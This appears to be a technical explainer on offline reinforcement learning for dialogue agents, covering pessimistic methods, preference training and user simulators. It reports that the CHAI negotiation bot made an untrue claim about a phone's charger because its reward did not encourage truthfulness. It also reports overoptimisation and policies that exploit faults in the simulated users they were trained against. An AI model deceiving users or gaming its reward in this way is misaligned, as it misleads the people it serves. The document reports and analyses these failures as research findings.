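Pessimistic learning, unlike imitation, uses the rewards in the log. This helps only if the rewards distinguish better choices from worse ones. Suppose that at one decision the old system took an action with an 80% success rate in half of all calls and an action with a 60% success rate in the other half. Copying these proportions gives 70% success. By the bound above, a pessimistic learner is sure to beat that if the margin for the better action is below five points. If both actions succeed about 80% of the time, the learner has nothing to gain and may do slightly worse by acting on noise.

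An experiment in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) illustrates the second situation. The data came from a policy that added only a little random choice to a good rule. Imitating that policy reached 96.8% of the best possible value. Conservative Q-learning and implicit Q-learning, which learns values only from logged actions, reached about 92%, and Q-learning with no penalty reached 24.7%. Pessimism prevented most of the damage from overestimation, but on this log imitation without further optimisation still worked better.

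Mixed logs can reverse the result. Kumar and colleagues trained simulated robots on an expert's data and on data that mixed the expert's movements with random ones. In the scores below, 100 is roughly expert performance.

| Robot and log | Imitation | Conservative Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Running robot, expert only | 107.0 | 104.8 |
| Hopping robot, expert only | 109.0 | 109.9 |
| Running robot, expert and random | 1.3 | 92.5 |
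| Hopping robot, expert and random | 10.1 | 110.5 |

Imitation copied the random movements along with the expert's, while conservative Q-learning used the rewards to tell them apart. But when a simulated hand had to turn a pen, with data partly from a policy that imitated human demonstrations, plain imitation scored 56.9 and conservative Q-learning 39.2. Robots also get a reward at almost every movement, whereas a dialogue log may have one success mark for a whole conversation, which makes good turns much harder to identify. A pessimistic policy may well fail to beat imitation on logs from one competent, consistent system.

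### Good actions that are rare

A pessimistic learner avoids rare actions whether they are bad or good. Suppose that one of the ten rare actions has a true success rate of 95%. With five tries, its Hoeffding lower bound can't exceed 0.45, so the pessimistic learner still confirms and succeeds 70% of the time. A learner that picks the highest estimate would choose the good action in about 59% of logs and average about 80% success, ten points more than the pessimistic learner.

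But the developers can't tell from the log which case they are in, and if no rare action is good, the bold learner loses ten points instead. A developer with reason to expect good rare actions can include that knowledge in a prior, as Smith and Winkler suggest. Developers can also use the margins to choose what to test next. Jin and colleagues point out that their penalty is the negative of the bonus that exploring learners add to uncertain actions. An action with a high estimate and a wide margin is a natural candidate for a small live trial, and a few dozen tries would usually distinguish 95% success from 60%.

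Even without such knowledge, choosing the action with the highest lower bound is only one way to be cautious. Another is to minimise the worst possible regret, which is the loss against the best action available. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* includes an example in which the two rules lead to different actions. Suppose that one greeting succeeds between 50% and 55% of the time, and another between 45% and 95%. The first has the higher lower bound, but it could fall 45 percentage points short of the second, while the second could fall at most ten points short of the first.

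Conservative Q-learning can penalise a good action even when the log contains many examples of it, because the penalty depends on the action's share of the log. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that the method performed worse on two robot tasks as the share of random data in an expert's log rose, though some of that decline may have come from having fewer expert examples. But in the formula above, the penalty for an action that the policy always takes is $\alpha$ if the action makes up half of the log and $9\alpha$ if it makes up a tenth, regardless of the number of examples.

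### Caution about value and safety for users

*On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025), a review, recommends pessimism where safety matters. For example, a self-driving car should avoid manoeuvres that have had too little testing. But the penalty depends on how much data there is for an action and ignores how much harm the action can do. Suppose a bank's telephone system has read out account details 2,000 times without checking the caller's identity, and the log counts 90% of those calls as successful. The lower bound on the success rate is 0.87, so a pessimistic learner will continue to read out details without checking identity.

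Pessimism can also make the learner reject a good action because the log has few examples of it. Calls from people in distress may be so rare that the log contains only five transfers to a crisis line. Even if all five went well, the transfer has a lower bound of 0.45, so the learner would prefer any ordinary reply with a long record of calls marked as successful. Collecting more calls of the usual kind would add few such cases. Developers can instead set the action in these states by hand, as NJFun's designers did in 20 of their 62 states, and let the learner choose only where a mistake is tolerable.

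## Language models as dialogue policies

NJFun chose between two actions, and the flight-booking learner chose among 74. A language model that writes its own replies chooses each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. A vocabulary of 20,000 tokens allows about 10<sup>43</sup> replies of ten tokens. The state is usually the whole conversation so far, which rules out a table of counts.

A pretrained language model makes up for some of this. It assigns a probability to every possible reply, and the probable replies are mostly fluent and relevant. Further training on the log makes these probabilities approximate the behaviour policy. The learner then has to find the best of the plausible replies instead of the best of all strings. It still has to use the recorded outcomes, and designs differ in whether they assign those outcomes to a complete reply, a single token or a whole conversation.

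### Choosing among candidate replies

In *CHAI*, Verma, Fu and colleagues (2022) trained a bot to sell second-hand goods by text chat. Their log contained negotiations between pairs of paid workers, who played buyer and seller for items from 6,682 Craigslist advertisements. The bot could send a message, offer a price, or accept or reject an offer. Its reward for a sale was ten times the ratio of the sale price to the list price. If an offer was rejected, the negotiation ended and the bot lost 20 points.

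CHAI's backup takes the highest Q-value among only a few replies proposed by GPT-2, an early language model. An ordinary backup would search every possible string, and extrapolation error would be severe. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on the negotiations and had it propose five replies for each logged turn. In a live chat, the system combines five proposed replies with five possible prices and scores all 25 combinations. Always taking the highest score made the bot repetitive, so it chooses at random, with probabilities proportional to $e^{Q}$. This makes it 2.7 times as likely to pick a reply worth 90% of the list price as one worth 80%.

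Verma and colleagues also tried adding either the conservative penalty or a KL penalty that kept prices near the logged ones. Each seller negotiated 200 times with each of five automated buyers. In the table, revenue is the sale price as a fraction of the list price, or zero if there was no sale.

| Seller | Deals closed | Average revenue |
|---|---|---|
| CHAI, no added penalty | 81.9% | 0.65 |
| CHAI, conservative penalty | 88.7% | 0.67 |
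| CHAI, price penalty | 79.8% | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 alone | 32.9% | 0.21 |
| Older system based on dialogue acts | 80.4% | 0.66 |

Adding Q-values to the language model made a large difference. Also adding a penalty made only a small one, probably because the limit on candidates had already removed most of the badly overestimated replies. The conservative version closed significantly more deals than the older system but did not earn significantly more. Its average sale was at about 76% of the list price, compared with 82% for the older system.

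Sixteen people then negotiated twice with each of three bots. They rated CHAI above GPT-2 alone for coherence (3.91 against 2.66 out of 5) and human-likeness (3.47 against 2.50). They did not rate the prices CHAI obtained, so the evidence that it gets better prices comes from the automated buyers. In one chat, CHAI said that a phone came with a charger, which the advertisement did not mention. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the reward encourages CHAI to be truthful.

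Scoring 25 candidates instead of 20,000 would only halve maximisation bias, from about four standard deviations of the estimation error to about two, if all options were equally good and their estimates had independent, normally distributed errors of the same size. The larger benefit is that plausible candidates resemble logged replies, so the errors should be smaller.

The animal bot that Cohen and colleagues ran on the Google Assistant provides some evidence on which candidates a backup should include. Separate programs supplied the bot's candidate utterances by filling templates or quoting sources. One version of the learner took the maximum over the candidates logged as available at the next step. Another searched the whole space of numerical encodings of utterances, including points that matched nothing the programs would produce. Cohen and colleagues expected the second version to overestimate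 values, and they limited the finished bot to candidates that the programs supplied.

In the live experiment, the version with the wider search lengthened conversations by 14%, compared with 30% for the version trained on real candidates. Explicit praise fell by 20% with the wider search but rose with the other version. When a different network encoded the conversation, the wider search lengthened conversations by 18%, compared with 23% for training on real candidates. The wider search was also paired with a lower discount factor, so the search may not be the only cause of the weaker results. Evaluators had rated the wider search higher in both comparisons.

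A policy gains little from choosing among candidate replies that are all alike. In 2022, Chow and colleagues at Google introduced a *mixture of experts* to make the candidates more varied. An encoder turns the conversation into a list of numbers. Each expert moves that list towards an intent, such as showing empathy or asking questions, and a shared decoder turns the result into words. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Expert Dialogue Management*, Gupta, Chow and colleagues (2023) trained policies to choose among 50 candidates, five from each of ten experts. They tested these policies in five-turn conversations with a simulated user, the language model DialoGPT. The reward was the sentiment of each user reply, which a classifier scored from −1 to 1.

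| Method | Casual Reddit conversations | Film dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | −0.65 | −2.18 |
| Maximising the next reward only | 4.30 | 1.30 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 4.25 | 1.47 |
| KL penalty | 3.69 | −0.07 |
| Best method that used the experts in training | 4.65 | 3.62 |

The figures are averages over 100 conversations. They appear to be undiscounted, because some exceed 3.36, the highest total that five such scores could reach with the study's discount factor of 0.8. The policies in the last three rows also predicted the user's next reply before scoring a candidate. Without that prediction, implicit Q-learning scored only 0.53 and −1.32.

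Maximising the next reward worked about as well as implicit Q-learning, so there was no evidence that the standard methods planned further ahead. The three methods that used the experts in training did better. One learned which expert to follow. This reduces the choice to ten actions and leaves far more data for each. *DiPS* (2026) simplifies the problem similarly by choosing among persuasion styles.

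The advantage was less clear when 80 people rated the bots. The three expert-based methods scored 0.57, 0.70 and 0.76 on improvement in sentiment, compared with 0.72 for implicit Q-learning.

### Estimating a value for every token

A system that selects complete replies can only send replies that its language model proposed. Token values can instead steer the text as the model writes it. The state is then the text so far, and the action is the next token. Within a reply, the next state is certain because the system just adds the token to the text, but once the reply ends, the next state depends on the user's answer, which is uncertain.

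If each token is an action, ten replies of 20 tokens require 200 decisions, and when the only reward comes at the end, the learning algorithm has to propagate it back through all of them. With a discount factor of 0.99 per token, the reward is worth only about 13% of its full value at the first token. Cohen and colleagues chose whole utterances as actions partly because it is hard to work out which words contributed to a good outcome.

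*Implicit Q-learning* avoids searching for the best next token during training. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* presents the general method, which Charlie Snell and colleagues adapted to text in 2022 as *implicit language Q-learning*. It trains a second function, $V(s)$, to minimise this average over the log:

$$\mathbb E\big[w\,(Q(s,a)-V(s))^2\big],\qquad w=\begin{cases}\tau & \text{if } Q(s,a)>V(s)\\ 1-\tau & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

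With $\tau=0.5$, $V(s)$ is the average Q-value of the logged actions. With $\tau=0.9$, a Q-value above $V(s)$ counts nine times as much as one equally far below, which moves $V(s)$ towards the Q-values of the better actions. $V(s)$ is called an *expectile* of the Q-values. As $\tau$ approaches 1, $V(s)$ approaches the highest Q-value among the logged actions.

The Q-values are trained with squared error to match $r+\gamma V(s')$, which averages over the different ways users respond to the same action. $V$ favours the better actions only after this averaging. An upper expectile of the raw outcomes would also favour actions that happened to be taken with easy users. Neither step uses the Q-value of a token that did not follow the same text in the log.

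In the eleven-action example, suppose again that one rare action succeeded five times out of five and each of the other nine succeeded three times out of five. The state's value is 0.69 with $\tau=0.5$, 0.73 with $\tau=0.9$ and 0.89 with $\tau=0.99$, while an ordinary maximum gives 1.00. The best action truly succeeds 70% of the time. One turn earlier, the learner compares this state with the menu that succeeds 75% of the time. It correctly chooses the menu when $\tau=0.9$ but not when $\tau=0.99$.

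Like the conservative penalty, the expectile depends on an action's share of the log, not on how many times the action was tried. Most conversation histories also have only one logged reply and one outcome, so averaging over users works only if the network gives similar conversations similar values. If the network memorised each outcome, $V$ would reflect the luck of individual conversations.

To write a reply, the system combines the learned values with a language model $\pi_\beta$ fine-tuned on the log:

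$$\pi(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_\beta(a\mid s)\,e^{\alpha\,(Q(s,a)-V(s))}$$

The difference $Q(s,a)-V(s)$ is the token's *advantage*. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 under the language model and advantages of −0.1 and 0.2. With $\alpha=5$, their weights become 0.36 and 0.82, so the second token is more than twice as likely as the first.

$V(s)$ is the same for every token in a state, so it cancels when the system normalises the probabilities. It matters in the original method, which trains a new policy to copy logged actions, weighting each more heavily the higher its advantage. A reply that did unusually well for its situation then counts for more than one that did well because the user was easy to please.

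Reweighting brings back part of the problem that the training avoided, because during generation it requires Q-values for every token the language model might produce, including tokens that never followed the preceding text in the log. Implicit language Q-learning therefore also uses a conservative penalty to keep the values of those unseen tokens low.

### Copying only the successful conversations

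*Filtered imitation* discards the conversations with poor outcomes and trains the language model to copy the rest. There are no Q-values to overestimate. If the log marks each conversation as a success or a failure, and the developers keep only the successes, a large enough log leads to the policy

$$\pi(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_\beta(a\mid s)\,\Pr(\text{success}\mid s,a)$$

This is Bayes' rule, and it changes the policy only gradually. If one reply succeeds 80% of the time and another 60%, filtering raises the odds of choosing the first over the second by a third.

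Suppose a charity's agents talk to equal numbers of willing and sceptical people. Of the willing, 80% donate. The agents address a sceptic's doubts in 20% of conversations, and 30% of those sceptics donate. In the other 80% the agents give up, and only 5% donate. Overall, 10% of sceptics donate. The agents addressed doubts in 60% of the successful conversations with sceptics, so a model that copies these conversations addresses doubts 60% of the time and persuades 20% of sceptics. That is twice the agents' rate, but always addressing doubts would persuade 30%. Only 11% of all the successful conversations are with sceptics, so the model also has few examples of how to answer them.

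Filtering also treats each conversation as a whole, so it discards both a conversation with a good opening and a bad ending and one with a bad opening and a good ending. Value learning can combine the good opening with the good ending if the network identifies a point where the two conversations are similar.

### Adding regenerated replies to the log

Value learning still needs good moves to combine, and the log may contain too few. In *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations*, Hong, Lin and colleagues (2024) used language models to try to add more. One of their logs contained 1,017 conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to donate up to $2 to the charity Save the Children.

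GPT-3.5 received each complete conversation and suggested better wording for three of the persuader's utterances. The researchers replaced one of these utterances with the suggested version. A second model, fine-tuned on the log, then wrote the rest of the conversation for both people. A language model assigned a reward after seeing a few logged examples. This made the dataset five times as large, and the researchers used it to train LLaMA-7B by implicit language Q-learning.

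Language models that had not been fine-tuned on the log tended to simulate donors who were too agreeable. The fine-tuned model tended to simulate average donors, so the researchers trained another model on the quarter of conversations with the lowest rewards and used it some of the time.

Fifteen people talked to each agent three times. Each agent also had 400 conversations with users simulated by GPT-3.5. Both filtered agents learned from the best quarter of their conversations.

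| Agent | Average donation, people | Average donation, simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Better of two prompted GPT-3.5 agents | $0.51 | $0.40 |
| Filtered imitation, original log | $0.31 | $0.42 |
| Filtered imitation, regenerated log | $0.35 | $0.51 |
| Value learning, conversations invented by GPT-3.5 | $0.52 | $0.64 |
| Value learning, regenerated log | $0.57 | $0.85 |

The most informative comparison is between the two agents trained on the regenerated log, because they differ mainly in how they learned. Value learning clearly did better with simulated users. With people, the difference was $0.22, and the standard error was about $0.14 if the conversations were independent. The $0.05 lead over the agent trained on invented conversations could easily be due to chance. Half of the simulated users were designed to be unfriendly or sceptical, which may explain why the gains were larger with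 simulated users than with people.

Hong and colleagues also trained agents to give emotional support, again with 15 testers. Value learning on the regenerated log reduced negative emotion by 1.7 points on a five-point scale, compared with 1.4 for filtered imitation on the same data.

No real person answered the regenerated utterances. When a suggestion resembles something in the log, the donor's generated answer has some support, because the model that wrote it had learned from real answers to similar utterances. But GPT-3.5's task was to improve on the persuader's words, and the more unusual its suggestion, the more the answer is a guess. The generated donor may also differ from the real one. GPT-3.5 can base its suggestion on an objection that the real donor raised later, but the model that writes the donor's answer has only the earlier text and may produce someone easier to persuade.

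Regeneration can also undermine pessimism. In an earlier example, a company's log contained no refund offers to customers who threatened to cancel. Suppose a language model writes 500 conversations in which such customers are offered a refund, and the customer stays in 450 of them. The Hoeffding lower bound for offering a refund is then 0.85, although no real customer has received the offer. The 500 conversations share the same model's errors, so they are closer to one guess than to 500 independent trials. Conservative Q-learning and expectiles are no safer, because the generated conversations also make the offer more common in the dataset. Developers can leave generated replies out of the counts and try the most promising ones on a few real users first.

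### Learning from preference pairs

Developers often train language models on *preference pairs*, each with two replies to the same prompt and a record of which one a person preferred. This setting is a one-step dialogue in which the prompt is the state and the complete reply is the action. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) analyse this case in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. They assume that a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ generated both replies and that the chance of a person preferring one depends on the difference between their rewards. For example, if the rewards differ by 1, the reply with the higher reward has a 73% chance of being preferred.

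One approach fits a reward model to the pairs and then maximises the estimated reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. *Direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, does this in one step. The best policy under a KL penalty satisfies $\hat r=\beta\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant, so the log-ratio can replace the reward model. Training maximises the sum over all pairs of

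$$\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(a_+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_+\mid x)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(a_-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_-\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $a_+$ is the preferred reply, $a_-$ is the other one, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$.

Both approaches suffer from *overoptimisation*, in which the estimated reward keeps rising while true quality falls. Huang and colleagues argue that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent it. The reason has to do with coverage, which they measure as

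$$\mathcal C^\pi=\mathbb E_\pi\!\left[\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}\right]$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error in the estimated reward under the new policy is at most

$$\sqrt{\mathcal C^\pi\cdot\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(\hat r-r)^2\big]}$$

Suppose the second factor, the average squared error on the reference model's replies, is 0.01. A policy with $\mathcal C^\pi=4$ then has an average error of at most 0.2. If a policy always gives one reply that has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the reference model, $\mathcal C^\pi$ is 10,000 and the limit on the average error is 10, which is too loose to be useful. The policy's KL divergence is only $\ln 10{,}000\approx 9.2$. Making the reply 100 times rarer adds 4.6 to the KL divergence but multiplies the limit on the error by ten. A $\beta$ large enough to control very rare replies would therefore restrict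 sensible changes among common ones.

The *chi-squared divergence* equals $\mathcal C^\pi-1$, apart from a constant factor in some definitions, so a penalty on it directly limits the possible error. Huang and colleagues combine it with the KL penalty by changing one line of DPO, replacing the logarithm of the probability ratio with the ratio plus its logarithm. If $\beta=1$ and one reply's estimated reward rises by 10, its probability grows about 22,000-fold under the KL penalty alone and about ninefold under the combined penalty, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1.

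The method's guarantee relies on single-policy coverage, whereas DPO may need all-policy coverage. With enough pairs, the learned policy is never much worse than the reference model. The proof depends on the assumed link between rewards and preferences. Huang and colleagues show that no method can achieve this guarantee for more general preferences.

The earlier objection that a language-model prior may not reflect the data applies only if the replies in the pairs were written by models other than the reference model. The paper's experiments also concern summaries, which have no later turns. In a support chat, people may prefer an immediate apology to a question about the fault, even if the question would solve the problem sooner. A preference between the two replies does not record that benefit.

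### How strict each method is

The scores above come from older models. CHAI used GPT-2, Gupta and colleagues tested on DialoGPT, and Hong and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-7B. Current models are far stronger, so prompting alone would be harder to beat, and their proposals and simulated replies would probably be better. The scores therefore do not show which method would work best with a current model. Work on learning from logs has continued in designs such as *DiPS* and *Grounded in Reality* (2025).

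The model's generation doesn't affect how strongly each method responds to a lucky result. The table applies several methods to the last decision in the eleven-action example, assuming that the language model proposes actions in their logged proportions. The column for the lucky action gives the probability of choosing the rare action that succeeded five times out of five. That action's true success rate is 60%, compared with 70% for "confirm".

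| Method | "Confirm" | Lucky action | True success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 80% | 2% | 68.0% |
| Filtered imitation | 81% | 3% | 68.1% |
| Best of 5 proposals | 90% | 10% | 69.0% |
| Best of 50 proposals | 36% | 64% | 63.6% |
| Advantage weighting, $\alpha=5$ | 80% | 9% | 68.0% |
| Advantage weighting, $\alpha=20$ | 9% | 91% | 60.9% |
| KL and chi-squared penalties, $\beta=1/20$ | 84% | 11% | 68.4% |

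Filtered imitation is hardly affected by the lucky result but also gains almost nothing. The number of proposals acts as a behaviour constraint, because the lucky action is usually missing from a set of five but present in a set of 50. Advantage weighting gives the same policy as a KL penalty with $\beta=1/\alpha$, so the last two rows differ only in the chi-squared term, which cuts the lucky action's probability from 91% to 11%.

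## Training against a learned simulator of the user

Hong and colleagues extended logged conversations by changing one utterance and generating the rest. A *user simulator*, a model that produces user replies, can generate whole conversations from the first message. The learner can then train on these conversations without interacting with real users.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained a user simulator on logged conversations, trained an assistant against it, and then tested the assistant with people. They used logs from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. To build the simulator, they fine-tuned a language model with 14 billion parameters to write the person's next message, given the conversation so far and a summary of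 what the person wanted. They then trained the assistant, a model with 3 billion parameters, in conversations with the simulator that lasted up to five exchanges.

Two other language models scored each finished conversation from 0 to 10. The learning algorithm, *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), generates several conversations for the same task and raises the probability of the assistant's replies in those that scored above average. The researchers repeated this until the average reward stopped rising, then had 283 people compare the resulting assistants.

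A simulator, unlike a log, exposes the learner to the consequences of its own mistakes. But the learner then depends on simulated replies, which are also estimates. NJFun's table of counts was a very simple user model of this kind, and it predicted about twice the reward that the learned policy obtained with real callers.

### How small faults accumulate

Suppose that each turn has a 5% chance of taking the conversation somewhere unlike anything in the log. The chance that this happens at least once within ten turns is

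$$1-0.95^{10}\approx 0.40$$

If each turn from a learned user simulator has a 5% chance of being faulty when the earlier turns were sound, the chance of at least one faulty turn in twenty is 64%. After the first faulty turn, the simulator has to continue from a history unlike those it learned from, so further faults probably become more likely.

A similar calculation gives an upper limit on the error in a predicted success rate. If the simulator puts at most 5% of its probability on the wrong replies at every turn, simulated and real conversations can be matched so that at least about 60% are identical for all ten turns. The predicted success rate can then be wrong by at most about 40 percentage points. The actual error is often much smaller, since many wrong replies lead to the same outcome as the right ones.

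Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, prove a general limit for a policy $\pi$ over $H$ turns:

$$\big|J_{\text{real}}(\pi)-J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)\big|\;\le\;R_{\max}\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}(H-i)\,\delta_i$$

The left side is the difference in expected total reward between real and simulated users, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward for one turn. The error $\delta_i$ is the average distance between the real and simulated probabilities of the next reply at turn $i$, which is twice the misplaced probability. Early errors have the largest weights because they can affect every later turn. If every $\delta_i$ equals $\delta$, the sum is $55\delta$ for ten turns and $210\delta$ for twenty.

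Wang and colleagues conclude that errors compound quadratically with the number of turns. However, they prove only an upper bound, and its quadratic growth relies on a reward at every turn. In their experiments the only reward comes at the end, so the same argument gives a bound that grows linearly.

These limits apply to a fixed policy. Optimisation selects the policy with the best simulated results, so it tends to favour policies for which simulated users cooperate more than real users would. Suppose a repair service needs six details from each customer. If it asks for them one at a time and loses 3% of customers at each question, 83% finish. If it asks for all six in one long message, 95% of simulated customers answer in full, but only 60% of real ones do. Optimisation therefore selects the long message, with a predicted completion rate of 95%, and the real rate is 60%, lower than if the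 service had asked one question at a time. If the old system never sent such a message, checking the simulator against the log would not reveal the fault.

Wang and colleagues report two faults of this kind in language models that play users. The models accept wrong answers too readily, and they give away the solution that the assistant is supposed to work out. A policy trained against such a model can come to depend on either fault.

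### Early simulators

In *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies*, Schatzmann and colleagues (2005) trained dialogue policies with several user models and found that the choice of model strongly affected both the policy's behaviour and its performance. A policy trained with a poor user model could do well when tested with the same model but fail with a more sophisticated one. They therefore questioned the common practice of using one user model for both training and testing.

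In *The Bottleneck Simulator*, Serban, Sankar and colleagues (2018) grouped similar states to try to get more out of limited data. Their system competed in the 2017 Amazon Alexa Prize, in which members of the public chatted with experimental programs and rated them from 1 to 5. At each turn, 22 components proposed responses, and the policy chose one.

The simulator sorted conversations into 60 groups, defined by ten kinds of user utterance (such as a request, a rejection or a greeting), three levels of sentiment, and whether the utterance consisted only of common words. To simulate a turn, it went through three steps:

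1. Neural networks predicted the next group from the full conversation and the chosen response.
2. The simulator drew a recorded conversation at random from that group.
3. The policy chose its next response from the full text of that conversation.

Everything the simulated user says was therefore said by a real person, but in a different conversation. The groups don't record the topic, so a simulated chat can jump from films to politics between turns.

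Grouping reduces the amount of data needed. A table of transitions between 1,000 states has 1,000 probabilities for each state and action, while a table of transitions to 60 groups has 60. The cost is that the simulator treats different conversations as interchangeable. Serban and colleagues divide the limit on the resulting error in Q-values into four parts:

| Source of error | Would a longer log from the same policy remove it? | Would more groups help? |
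|---|---|---|
| Conversations in one group have different values | No | Yes |
| Too few examples to estimate the transitions | Yes | No, each group would have fewer |
| The old policy determined which conversations fill each group | No | Not necessarily |
| No model that works through the groups can match real users | No | Yes |

An experiment in a small text adventure game showed the trade-off. The researchers trained a player until it completed 15% of games, then kept training it in a simulator built from about 1,500 recorded moves. The completion rate reached 17.0% with four groups, 24.8% with 16, 36.8% with 24 and 29.8% with 32. They decided when to stop training by testing the player in the real game, so this was not purely offline learning.

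Three live trials of the chat system produced about 3,000 user ratings in total. The closest competing method was REINFORCE, which learned directly from the logged conversations.

| | First trial | Second trial | Third trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck Simulator | 3.15 ± 0.20 | 2.92 ± 0.12 | 3.06 ± 0.17 |
| REINFORCE | 2.86 ± 0.21 | 3.06 ± 0.12 | 3.03 ± 0.18 |

Serban and colleagues emphasise the first result, which was statistically significant. But when the trials are weighted by precision, the average difference between the two policies is −0.01 ± 0.13. The trials therefore provide no evidence that training against the simulator worked better than learning directly from the log.

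Returns in the simulator also predicted user ratings poorly. A policy that learned only to predict human scores for single responses did about as well in simulation as the policy trained there, with average returns of −6.46 and −6.54 respectively. In the first live trial, users rated the score-prediction policy 2.80 and the simulator-trained policy 3.15.

### Penalising uncertain simulations

In 2020, two groups working on simulated robots made this kind of training pessimistic. The method of Yu, Thomas and colleagues, in *MOPO*, trains several models of the environment on the log, generates experience from them, and replaces each predicted reward $\hat r$ with

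$$\tilde r(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a)$$

Here $u$ estimates the models' uncertainty about what follows, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The learner then optimises as usual. A simulated conversation loses reward at each uncertain turn.

The justification is a variant of the equation for the gap between a policy's predicted and true value. The earlier version weighted each one-step error by how often the policy makes that choice with real users. Exchanging the roles of the model and the real users gives

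$$\hat V^\pi(s_0)-V^\pi(s_0)=\sum_{s,a}\hat d^\pi(s,a)\,e(s,a)$$

The weight $\hat d^\pi(s,a)$ now counts visits in simulated conversations, and $e$ is the same one-step error as before, but computed with the true value of the next state instead of the predicted one. As in pessimistic value iteration, the penalised value is a lower bound on the true value if $\lambda u \ge e$ for every state and action. In practice $e$ is unknown, so the guarantee depends on how well $u$ estimates it.

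*MOReL*, by Kidambi, Rajeswaran and colleagues, treats a state-action pair as unknown if any two models' predictions for it differ by more than a set threshold. Choosing that action in that state ends the simulated conversation in a penalised terminal state. If the difference is below the threshold, there is no penalty.

A *robust MDP* replaces the single model with a set $\mathcal P$ of plausible ones and looks for the policy with the best worst case:

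$$\max_\pi\;\min_{P\in\mathcal P}\;V^\pi_P$$

Petrik and colleagues also used a set of models, but they maximised the guaranteed advantage over an existing policy. To solve the problem efficiently, researchers usually let the worst case vary independently from state to state. The simulated user can then be impatient at one turn and confused at the next, whichever does more harm. Over a long dialogue, this can make the policy far too cautious.

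The earlier example of customers who threaten to cancel shows how the methods differ. Suppose the log contains many discount offers and no refund offers, and developers train five user models on it. The models predict that 54%, 55%, 55%, 55% and 56% of customers will stay if offered a discount. For a refund, they predict 40%, 80%, 85%, 90% and 95%. In this example, $u$ is the standard deviation of the five predictions.

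| Method | Discount | Refund | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 55% | 78% | Refund |
| MOPO, $\lambda=1$ | 54% | 58% | Refund |
| MOPO, $\lambda=2$ | 54% | 39% | Discount |
| MOReL, threshold of 20 points | 55% | Unknown, penalised | Discount |
| Worst of the five models | 54% | 40% | Discount |

With a threshold of 60 points, MOReL would accept the full 78% for the refund. All of these methods fail if the models in the ensemble agree on a wrong prediction, as they often do.

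Another precaution is to keep the simulated part of each conversation short. Developers can start from a point in a logged conversation and let the policy and the simulator continue for only a few turns. If each turn has a 5% chance of leading to a situation unlike those in the logs, the risk is 14% over three turns and 40% over ten. MOPO uses short branches like these. The learner still needs an estimate of what happens after the simulation stops, usually a learned Q-value. The starting points also come from the old policy's conversations, so short branches may never reach the later situations that the new policy creates.

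### Variation among users

Simulated replies can vary because users differ or because the log contains too little data to show how they would respond. Only the second source of variation, epistemic uncertainty, calls for pessimism.

Suppose that 10,000 logged callers have answered the question "Do you want to travel in the morning?", half of them with yes. Five user models will all give "yes" a probability of about 50%. For a question that nobody has asked before, the models might give 10%, 10%, 50%, 90% and 90%. The average is 50% in both cases, and so is the total variance of the answer, 0.25. But the variance has two parts. If $p_k$ is the probability under model $k$,

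$$\text{total variance}=\text{average of }p_k(1-p_k)\;+\;\text{variance of }p_k$$

The parts are 0.25 and 0 for the familiar question, and 0.122 and 0.128 for the new one. The second part measures disagreement between models, which more data should reduce.

A penalty on the total variance would discourage both questions equally. This would be a serious mistake in a dialogue system, because a question is worth asking only if different users give different answers. If every caller wanted to travel in the morning, the system would not need to ask what time they preferred. The penalty would steer the policy towards questions with predictable answers, or away from questions altogether, and adding more conversations to the log would not change this.

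MOPO's standard version can make this mistake because its $u$ is the largest standard deviation that any one network predicts for the next state, which includes real variation. This matters little for the simulated robots in its tests, whose movements are almost deterministic, but it would matter much more with people, whom Suh and colleagues call "highly stochastic" because they rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated.

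When the simulators write text, developers can measure their disagreement by running many conversations with each simulator from the same point and comparing the success rates. Comparing one reply from each isn't enough, because two replies may differ only in wording, or because users themselves vary. With 100 conversations per simulator, the standard error of each success rate can be as high as five percentage points, so small differences are weak evidence that the simulators disagree.

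### Language models that play the user

The usual simulator today is a general-purpose language model instructed to act as a user. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this distorts a test of customer-service tasks. An agent based on GPT-5.5 succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with real users, and in 82.4% to 84.4% when three leading commercial models played the user. Two smaller models with no training for the role made the tasks too hard, lowering success to about 48%. The agent was fixed throughout, so none of these differences came from optimisation.

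Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, nevertheless used a prompted model, GPT-4o-mini, to train an assistant that asks more questions. Given a conversation so far, the method continues it for a few turns after each possible reply. It then scores the outcome as

$$\text{task success}-\min(\text{cost of text},1)+\text{interactivity}$$

The penalty is proportional to the number of tokens the user has to read and write. Another language model rates interactivity from 0 to 1. The reward for a reply is the average score over several continuations. The researchers tried limiting continuations to one, two and three turns, and higher limits generally gave better results.

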